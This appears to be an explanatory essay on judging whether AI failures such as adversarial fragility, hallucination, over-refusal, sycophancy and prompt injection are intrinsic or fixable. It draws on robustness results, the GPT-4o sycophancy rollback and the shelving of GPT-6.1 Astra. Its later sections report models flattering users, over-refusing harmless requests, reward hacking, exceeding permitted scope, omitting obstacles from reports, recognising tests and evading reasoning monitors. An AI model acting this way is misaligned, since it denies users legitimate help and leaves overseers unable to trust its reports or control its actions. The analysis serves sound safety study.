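Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in at least one artificial task, making a model robust to an attacker who slightly alters its inputs must lower its accuracy on unaltered ones. In a simplified version of the task, each input belongs to one of two classes, plus or minus, and contains two kinds of clue. One strong clue matches the true class 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many faint clues together reveal the class almost perfectly, but the attacker can make them look exactly like those of the other class.

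Consider an input whose strong clue points to plus and whose faint clues point to minus:

- Without an attacker, it almost certainly belongs to minus, and 5% of minus inputs look like this.
- With an attacker, 95% of plus inputs look like this.

A classifier that answers "plus" here is right about the attacked inputs and wrong about the ordinary ones. Since 95% is 19 times 5%, each percentage point of error on ordinary inputs allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore gets at most 19% right under attack. One that uses only the strong clue gets 95% right on both. No architecture or training method can avoid this, so in the artificial task the trade-off is permanent even on the lowest rung of the ladder.

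Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image datasets are different. In the datasets they measured, pictures of different classes were separated by more than twice the largest change the attacker could make. The attacker therefore can't turn two pictures from different classes into the same image, so there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures.

The two results are compatible because they concern different data. Yang's argument also shows only that a good classifier exists, not that training will find it. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet standard training finds an accurate one that is easy to fool. In that task, training against an attacker finds the classifier that is both accurate and robust.

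### The measured gap for image classifiers

The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks this trade-off. Its main CIFAR-10 table lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Most of the robust models on it were trained on attacked pictures, a method called *adversarial training*.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0% |
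| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Two networks combined, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Between 2018 and 2024, both kinds of accuracy rose, so better methods moved the whole curve. Most of the accuracy lost to robustness in 2018 was therefore not a necessary loss. However, the 2024 model in the third row is a much larger network, trained with 300 million additional generated images. A developer without the computing power to train such a model faces a worse curve.

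The combined networks beat the standard model on ordinary pictures, but that model is a single, smaller network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by matching 184 robust models with standard models that have the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures under the same attack rules. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one. Among the exact matches, the gaps were 7.9, 8.5 and 14.0 points, respectively.

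These averages include old methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on ordinary pictures, while Bunzel reports 95.34% and 96.0% for standard models with two common architectures. The gap for the best models is therefore probably closer to 2 points, though it might be wider if the standard models had also been trained on the additional generated images.

Testing only one training method can exaggerate how much capability is lost by removing a failure. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that, on one small network, training against a stronger attacker lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under attack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. Another training method reached 82.63% and 51.00%, better on both measures than either version of the first.

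The evidence for image classifiers is therefore mixed. The loss in ordinary accuracy has shrunk a lot, but even the 2024 model in the third row gets about 26% of attacked pictures wrong. If ε is 5%, no model on the leaderboard reaches it, however much ordinary accuracy it gives up, and nobody has shown whether a better method could.

### Hallucination and breadth

A language model can avoid false statements by saying very little, so the capability at risk is *breadth*, the range of valid things it can produce. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in 2024 with a game. An opponent secretly picks a "language", which here means any set of valid strings, from a known list and reveals its strings one by one. A generator must then produce new strings from the same language.

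Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some generator eventually stops making mistakes, whichever language the opponent picks, but it loses breadth in doing so. Kalavasis and colleagues asked in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) whether that loss is avoidable. Kalai and colleagues summarise the two works as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any generator that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid strings or misses part of the valid range.

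Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all except one forbidden number. After a million examples, 7 hasn't appeared. It may be forbidden, or it may not have come up yet. A generator risks an error if it produces 7 and may miss a valid number if it doesn't. A safe strategy is to produce larger and larger numbers. Once the generator passes any forbidden number, it makes no more mistakes, but it never returns to the smaller numbers it skipped.

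The theorem rules out only the combination of zero errors and full breadth, because missing a single valid string counts as a loss of breadth. It doesn't rule out an error rate of 0.1% with nearly full breadth. It also gives no failure rate for real text, unlike the bound based on facts that appear once in the training data.

Later work has started to study the tradeoff between errors and breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of breadth and error rate, some collection of languages allows exactly that combination and nothing stricter. The tradeoff therefore depends on the collection, and the paper leaves open when a generator can gain breadth by accepting more errors. Developers have to measure how much capability a model loses when they remove hallucination, because they can't derive it from this theory.

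### What users lose when a model abstains

Abstention, such as replying "I don't know", is the simplest way to exchange breadth for fewer errors. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions on which a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or not attempt an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as the most correct answers with the fewest incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on it in 2025:

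| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors and lost only 2 points of accuracy. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it answered only 48%, it would have got about 12% of all questions right and 36% wrong. The newer model did much better, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

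These are two different models, not one model before and after a fix, so abstention alone may not explain the improvement. The newer model also still hallucinated often, giving more wrong answers than right ones.

Users of the newer model get no specific answer to about half the questions and have to look elsewhere. They also lose guesses that might have been useful. Unlike a doubtful drug dose, a doubtful name for a half-remembered actor is worth having if it takes ten seconds to check.

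The value of abstention therefore depends on the cost of an error. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs k points, the newer model comes out ahead when

22 − 26k > 24 − 75k

which is true when k is greater than about 0.04. For SimpleQA questions, the newer model is better unless a wrong answer does less than a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Abstaining at the right time doesn't necessarily require a larger model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate how confident it should be. But training a model to abstain may make it decline questions it could have answered. To measure that loss, the investigator should have the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

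### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make them refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" This is called *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that safety training enabled two models to withstand more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%.

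Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, measured both errors as they strengthened the training. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on general instructions and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. One version learned to respond to harmful requests with only a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". Another learned to give only the reason for refusing, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal. The table shows the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that each version answered, and the share of harmful requests it answered on whichever of two benchmarks it did worse.

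| Safety examples | Refusal statements: harmless answered | Refusal statements: harmful answered | Reasons: harmless answered | Reasons: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 3% | 65% | 6% |
| 512 | 32% | 0% | 71% | 4% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 1% | 67% | 3% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 1% | 66% | 2% |

More training on refusal statements made the model slightly safer but much less useful. Training on reasons gave a better tradeoff. The model made fewer errors of both kinds after training on 2,048 examples with reasons than after training on 256 with refusal statements. Kim and Kim attribute this to stock refusals teaching the model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request.

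Even the better method, training on reasons, can reduce the share of harmless requests a model answers. In Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, that share fell from 71% to 56% as the number of training examples rose. The grading counted any reply with a disclaimer as a refusal, so outright refusals were probably less common than these percentages imply.

The difference does not show up in general benchmarks. With 256 safety examples, Llama's average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning was 53.9 after training on refusal statements and 53.3 after training on reasons, so someone who checked only that average would have concluded that both fixes reduced capability by about the same amount.

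Other methods also improve the balance. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that 248 harmless training examples, written to contain the phrases that set off refusals, worked better than about 22,000 general ones. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) changed the safety training of Llama 3.1 and raised full compliance with harmless prompts from 30% to 54%.

But a model can refuse less often without getting a better curve. *EmoRSS* (2026) reduced refusals of harmless but emotional requests in two models. Compliance with harmful requests stayed the same in Llama 3.1 but rose from 0.52% to 2.08% in Qwen3, so Qwen3 may only have moved along its existing curve. The study also checked whether replies were useful, since a model can acknowledge a user's feelings without answering the question. Out of 128 harmless requests, Llama gave a real answer to 112, up from 98, and Qwen3 to 119, up from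 110.

Comparing released models can show that a tradeoff was avoidable. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (−0.03). On one benchmark, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters refused 11.12% of harmless requests and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, so Llama's over-refusal was not necessary for its level of safety on that benchmark.

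There may still be a trade-off within each model despite the missing correlation. Models from different developers can be on different trade-off curves, and pooling them hides the slope of each curve. To find the slope, the investigator has to vary the strength of the training on one model, as Kim and Kim did.

### Switch off the components linked to the failure

Experiments inside a trained model can show whether a failure and a capability depend on the same parts. The investigator finds components whose activity correlates with the failure, switches them off, and measures the failure rate and a broad range of other abilities. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components provides a control.

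- If the failure disappears and the other abilities remain, the two are separable, and the altered model is itself a successful repair.
- If a useful ability disappears along with the failure, they share parts in this model. Different training might still separate them.
- If the failure remains, the experiment gives no information about the cost of removing it.

Research on hallucination has mostly produced the last result or left the cost unmeasured. *H-Neurons* (2025) introduced a way to find a small set of neurons (individual units of a network) whose activity signals a hallucination. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) switched off such neurons in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested each model on 200 new questions per subject. The hallucination rate within the same subject rose by 0.19 percentage points, a change that chance could easily explain (p = 0.316).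 Making the neurons more active didn't have a significant effect either.

The neurons made up less than 0.1% of those in the relevant layers. The study concludes that they are reliable signs of hallucination but not enough to control it, probably because many other neurons contribute. A developer could use them to detect likely hallucinations but could not remove the failure by switching them off.

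*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that altering such neurons had some effect on hallucination, though less than *H-Neurons* had reported. But it didn't test whether the models kept their general abilities, so the change might reflect general damage. The paper describes this as the most important thing to check next.

### Why an observed cost is not proof

Every measured curve depends on the methods that produced it. For example, in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models on simulated tasks that require tools, such as deleting files to free disk space. Other models scored each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness. Plaut trained for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one after the other, and for both at once.

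Safer models were less helpful, and the results fell close to a straight line that explained 77% of the variation. Training for safety and helpfulness at once only produced another point on that line. An investigator could easily take this for a failure that comes with capability, since four models and several training schemes all showed the same tradeoff.

But the tasks didn't force a choice between safety and helpfulness. The training data contained attempts that scored well on both measures, and in many tasks an agent could use its tools to gather information and then offer the user clear options without taking the risky action itself. All the runs were based on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse attempts. Plaut notes that methods designed for several goals at once may do better.

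This suggests an easy check when every fix seems to reduce capability. The investigator can search existing outputs, including those of other models and of people, for answers that avoid the failure and are still fully useful. If such answers exist for most of the test cases, the task isn't the obstacle, and the developer should look for a training method that makes the model produce them reliably. If nobody can produce such an answer even with unlimited time, the loss of capability may come from the task, as in the artificial example with the strong and faint clues.

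## Combine the results into a verdict and decide what to do

The five markers often give conflicting results, but someone still has to decide whether to close the case. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model very *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. These accounts are detailed enough to apply the whole procedure to this failure.

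### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

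OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but praised the longer second account, which he compared to a good report on a service outage, except that this incident was "an AI personality bug". Only part of the problem turns out to be fixable, although the word "bug" implies that all of it is.

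During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each of the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

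A calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the model can either correct the user or agree. The main signal gives the correction 0.8 and the agreement 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The combined reward depends on how much weight the ratings get:

| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for correcting the user | Reward for agreeing |
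|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards approval would look safe when tested separately, but together they would make training favour the wrong answer.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but those who raised concerns were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it because of that result and later called this the wrong decision.

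The trial was a poor check because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. These measures overlap with the signal the update had added to training. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on them whether or not its answers had improved.

### Apply the markers to sycophancy

The description of the failure should not include its cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern of single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Under that definition, the first marker is automatically true because the description includes the objective. A testable description would be "When a user states a false belief and asks for an opinion, the model agrees in 30% of trials." Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives such a rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

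GPT-4o also has two failures to judge: the sudden rise in sycophancy in April 2025, and the sycophancy it had before then and kept after the rollback.

OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so anyone who trains a model on user approval should expect some sycophancy. But OpenAI explained the rise in sycophancy only after it had happened, and the rollback removed the new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with every other change in the update. Repeating the update's training without that signal, and with everything else unchanged, would show how much the signal contributed.

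Whether sycophancy grows with capability is unclear, and the incident can't settle it because both versions were GPT-4o. Reward hacking is a related failure, since a sycophantic model also raises its score without doing the job properly. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports reward hacking rates from tests by the startup Gray Swan: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences between leading developers suggest that training methods matter a great deal. But the tests did not measure sycophancy, so they shouldn't count for or against this marker.

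The sycophancy that remained after OpenAI's rollback also occurs in other developers' models. Chen and colleagues repaired sycophancy in a small open model, and Zhang and colleagues built an automated system that repairs it too. This recurrence is weak evidence that the failure is intrinsic, because developers commonly train on human preferences, an obvious shared cause. The sudden rise in sycophancy, by contrast, did not recur even across two versions of the same model.

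Attempts at repair, by contrast, suggest that sycophancy is a fixable defect. The best method in Chen and colleagues' study reduced it even on a benchmark hidden from the AI agents. But nearly all the methods used the same idea, and nobody ran an adaptive retest, so the improvement may be only a broad patch.

To measure the side effects of removing sycophancy, the investigator should also count how often the model rejects correct statements. If a fix cuts agreement with false beliefs from 40% to 10% but raises the rejection of true ones from 5% to 30%, the model has mostly learned to disagree with users, whether or not they are right.

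OpenAI warned in its first account that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects, which suggests that some tradeoff exists in practice. But the task itself doesn't seem to require a tradeoff. A good teacher can point out a pupil's mistake and still be encouraging, so most cases have an answer that is both supportive and honest. Chen and colleagues found slightly lower instruction-following scores after the sycophancy repair, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

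### Why the verdict splits

The rise in sycophancy was a fixable defect. The rollback counts as a successful repair without changing the architecture, because the previous version was less sycophantic and people had been using it until that week. The only known drawback is that the rollback also removed the update's other improvements. OpenAI has not published how large these were. If they exceeded the tolerated loss δ, the developer would have to show that it could restore them without the sycophancy, for example by adding them back one at a time.

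It is still unclear whether the remaining sycophancy is fixable. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced, and a rollback can't remove a failure that the older version also had. The training objective favours sycophancy, but repairs have reduced it in other models with little measured loss of performance. The evidence leans towards a fixable defect if some sycophancy is tolerable. Sycophancy seems unlikely to disappear entirely while developers reward models for human approval.

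Treating the two failures as one would lead to a mistake. An investigator who looked only at the rollback would have stopped investigating while the older problem remained, and one who concluded that all models trained on human feedback are sycophantic might have left the harmful update in place.

### Combine markers with likelihood ratios

When several markers point in the same direction, it is tempting to count them. But markers differ in strength, and some repeat the same evidence. Bayes' rule makes both problems visible. Each result gets a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the result would occur if the failure were intrinsic with how often it would occur if the failure were fixable:

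Lᵢ = P(result i | intrinsic) / P(result i | fixable)

odds after the tests = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × …

A ratio above 1 supports "intrinsic", a ratio below 1 supports "fixable", and a marker that nobody has measured gets a ratio of 1.

The numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody has calibrated a likelihood ratio for any of the five markers. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds and finds four results that point towards an intrinsic failure:

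- The objective predicts the failure: ratio 3.
- Independently trained models share it: ratio 3.
- It returns after a targeted fix: ratio 2.
- Every fix tried reduces capability: ratio 2.

If the four results are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 to 1, or 97%.

These results may well not be independent. If all the models have the same objective, and that objective causes the failure, then finding the failure in several models adds nothing to the first result. The last two results may also come from the same few attempts at repair. If each pair is counted once, the odds are 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or 86%. The markers will often overlap only partly, so the probability will then be between 86% and the figure that assumes independence.

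The difference matters most when a repair seems to work. A genuine repair proves that a failure is fixable, whatever the other markers show, but the tests of the repair can be wrong. Suppose 60% of fixable failures and 3% of intrinsic ones would pass these tests. A pass then divides the odds that a failure is intrinsic by 20. An investigator who counted the same evidence twice and started from 36 to 1 would still put the probability of "intrinsic" at 64% and would reject the repair, even if it had worked. Starting from 6 to 1, the probability falls to 23%. The best response to such a pass is a stricter retest.

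A probability also doesn't determine the action by itself. Let p be the probability that the failure is intrinsic, C the harm from closing the case wrongly, and c the harm from limiting the model needlessly. If these are the only two choices, limiting it is better when

p > c / (C + c)

If a wrong closure does nine times as much harm as a needless limit on use, the threshold is 10%. Both 86% and 97% are far above it, so the investigator should limit the model's use either way. Abandoning all work on a repair might require 95%, and the overlap between the markers would then matter because 95% falls between the two figures.

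To calibrate the ratios, researchers would need many past failures with known outcomes, with the markers recorded before anyone knew the outcome. If the failure rate had risen with capability in 60% of the intrinsic cases and 20% of the fixable ones, that marker would have a ratio of 3. Until such data exist, reporting low, medium or high confidence is better than reporting a percentage. The calculation can still reveal double counting and show which uncertain marker could change the decision.

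### Verdicts on five failures

The table applies the markers to five failures, with sycophancy split in two. The verdicts and confidence levels are judgments, not measurements.

| Failure | Held fixed | Does the objective favour it? | Does it grow with capability? | Does it recur without a common cause? | Does it return after a fix? | Does removal cost capability? | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
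| Miscounting the letter r, GPT-4o | Architecture and tokenizer | Unclear | No | Unclear | Not on new words | Little, in similar training | Fixable: high |
| Failing at four-digit multiplication, small transformer | Architecture and next-token objective | No | No change with more layers | Unclear | Not on new products | Not measured | Fixable: high |
| Inventing rare facts, base model | Pretraining objective and data | Yes | Not measured | No, shared objective | Mixed results | Yes, for zero errors | Intrinsic to calibrated models: high |
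| Sycophancy, rise of April 2025 | GPT-4o's architecture | Yes | Not measured | No, absent from the earlier version | Not tested | Only the update's other gains | Fixable: high |
| Sycophancy, remaining level | Reward for human approval | Yes | Not measured | No, shared kind of feedback | Not on new cases; no adaptive retest | Little so far | Undecided, leaning towards fixable: low |
| Prompt injection | Instructions and data in one sequence | The architecture does | In one older contest | No, shared architecture | Yes, after a narrow fix | Yes, for total removal | Intrinsic at a rate of zero: medium. Undecided at a small rate |

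None of the rows has a clear "yes" for recurrence without a common cause, so that marker adds little to any of these verdicts.

The verdict on hallucination applies only before post-training, which can teach a model to abstain.

Newer measurements show that the success rate of prompt injection can vary widely among models with the same general design. UA.News reports that Gray Swan's attackers, using 15 different indirect attacks, had a 94.3% chance of compromising Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL but only a 2.3% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even at 2.3%, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

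### What to do after each verdict

A fixable defect needs a repair and a *regression test*, which checks before every later release that the failure has not come back. The issue can then be closed. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even if users liked the model in trials.

The regression test should include new examples each time, because the old ones may end up in training data. It should also measure the opposite error, which for sycophancy means rejecting correct statements. The developer can close the case once the repaired model passes the retests and loses no more than δ of its useful capability. The developer should record the failure rates before and after the repair, and what would reopen the case.

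When a failure is intrinsic, the operator should do four things:

- Limit the uses in which the failure can cause serious harm. A model that invents rare facts might help to draft a biography but not supply dates for a legal document from memory.
- Put a check outside the model, such as a program that compares each date with a database. If the model is wrong 5% of the time and the check catches 80% of its errors, 1% of answers will still be wrong. A second language model may catch fewer, since the two may make the same mistakes.
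- Accept a particular failure rate in writing. The person who accepts it should be responsible for the harm, and the operator should measure the rate after the check as well as before it.
- Set a date for review. A new architecture or training objective can change what was held fixed, and with it the verdict.

If it's still unclear whether a failure can be fixed, the model needs interim limits and a test that could settle the question. For the remaining sycophancy, an operator might ensure that the model's assessment of a user's medical or financial plan is never the only one. Meanwhile, the developer could train copies of one base model on the same data, varying how strongly the training rewards human approval. It would measure how often each copy agrees with false beliefs and rejects true ones, and how helpful it is in general, then run an adaptive retest on the best copy.

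If one copy's sycophancy falls below the tolerated rate without much loss of helpfulness, the failure is fixable. If helpfulness drops whenever sycophancy does, the failure may be intrinsic to rewarding approval, and the developer should try a different kind of repair before deciding. The test also needs a deadline. Otherwise, temporary limits can become permanent without anyone deciding they are necessary, or staff can gradually stop enforcing them.

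### Reliability within one deployment

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, May 2026) argues that closing cases one at a time will never exhaust the list of failures for a model used for everything, but that the list may be short for a model with one well-defined job.

Their negative result concerns a *finite intervention dictionary*, a fixed list of remedies that can include tools and checks outside the model. Suppose new kinds of failure keep appearing, and no finite list that covers the earlier kinds also covers the next one. Any list then misses some later failure, so it can't guarantee a low error rate for every kind.

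This follows almost directly from the assumption that new kinds of failure never run out. It is also a worst-case claim. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that the failures the list misses may be so rare that together they hardly matter. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every kind of failure, but the overall failure rate could still be low.

The positive result applies to what they call a *deployment patch*, a use with fixed kinds of input, users, documents, rules, tasks and standards for a correct answer over a fixed period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is one patch, and reviewing contracts from several is another. They assume that such a deployment has a limited number of failure kinds, |C|, and that a few common kinds cause most of the errors. If developers fix the m most common kinds, the share of errors removed is roughly

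F = ln m / ln |C|

Let e be the error rate at the difficult points in an answer before any fixes, and ε the tolerated rate there. The remaining rate is (1 − F) × e. Setting this to at most ε and solving for m gives

m ≥ |C|^(1 − ε/e)

Suppose there are 17 kinds of failure and the model errs at 10% of the difficult points. Cutting that rate to 5% takes 5 fixes, since 17^0.5 is about 4.1. Cutting it to 1% takes 13. The first few fixes greatly reduce the error rate, but reaching a very low rate requires fixing most of the 17 kinds of failure.

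Rare kinds of failure are also hard to find. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. These figures assume that the number of known kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of failures, which the researchers chose to fit published lists of errors and did not derive. They also note that nobody has published the direct test for a language model, which would count the distinct kinds found as the sample of failures grows.

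The evidence that a few kinds of error dominate also has a weakness. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of 14 models in which two types of error, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86.35% of failures on a programming benchmark. But an AssertionError usually means only that the program gave a wrong result. Hundreds of unrelated mistakes can cause that, and no single repair will remove them all. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are a noisy guide to the underlying failures. They also cite a benchmark on which letting models run their code helped with syntax errors but not with logic errors.

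The calculation assumes that each fix completely removes one kind of failure. Some fixes do. For example, a decoder that blocks any token that would break a required format makes format errors impossible. Other fixes only change which errors remain. In one study, letting a model do its arithmetic in Python raised its score on a set of difficult word problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problems.

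The formula also gives the error rate for each difficult point, not for the whole answer. With 20 such points and a 1% error rate at each, about 18% of answers will contain at least one error if the errors are independent. Long tasks may have many more difficult points. Arbuzov and colleagues have not tested their framework on agents that work through many steps, where they expect the number of kinds of failure may grow faster.

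An operator can check whether its own deployment is bounded in this sense by sorting observed failures by cause and counting the kinds that have occurred exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of failures gives an estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Kalai and colleagues use the same estimator for rare facts. If 6 kinds occurred once among 300 failures, the chance is about 2%. If 90 kinds did, the chance is about 30%, and the operator should rely on general limits because new kinds of failure will keep appearing that its list of fixes doesn't cover. The operator has to restart the count when users, documents or tools change, because the change can bring in new failures.

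A verdict of "intrinsic" means the weakness is permanent, but an operator can still use the model for a job where the weakness hardly ever shows up or where a simple external check catches it. That doesn't show the model is suitable for other jobs.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a harder version of the same decision in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

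OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. If so, it was treating the failure as one that different post-training could fix. That diagnosis is plausible, but keeping the base model is only weak evidence for it. Pretraining is expensive, so a company would probably keep the model even if it were unsure of the cause.

The predecessor's results give some support to the diagnosis. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The more capable model did better on this test, which counts against the idea that the failure becomes steadily more common as capability increases.

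Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the opposite result from a different test, in which the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation. The 0% result therefore doesn't generalise to all behaviour beyond a model's authorised scope.

There was also a sign that keeping the model within its authority could make it less capable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off in safety and alignment. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. A model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle has more chances to bypass a restriction. But one model gives only one point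 on the trade-off curve, so this result doesn't show that a persistent model has to overstep its authority.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it is meant to be the company's most capable model for complex professional work. The delay lasted less than two months, which suggests OpenAI no longer considered the problems serious enough to prevent a release.

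Not all of the problems had gone away. OpenAI's assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1.

This verdict probably has to be split too. Overstepping looks fixable, with medium confidence, if the new model does as well as GPT-6 Astra on tests of scope and remains persistent. Inaccurate reporting is undecided, since it was still worse than in GPT-6 Astra after another round of work. It also isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 uses GPT-6.1's base model. If it doesn't, its results can't show that further post-training repaired the shelved model.

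Passing a test is now weaker evidence of a repair than it used to be. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in use, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Until a better test settles the question, an operator should not rely on the model's own report of its work. Software outside the model can record every command and file change, and compare that record with the model's report. The operator can also require a person's approval before the model uses a new account, tool or server. As a similar precaution, OpenAI resumed its own training only after cutting off its most capable models' internet access, according to Bloomberg.

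The deciding test for inaccurate reporting would mix ordinary work with tasks that contain planted obstacles, such as a missing file, so that the model would find the tests hard to recognise. Graders would compare each of the model's reports with the activity log. OpenAI could then train the model to report obstacles, repeat the test with new kinds of obstacle, and check whether the model still finishes difficult tasks as often as before.
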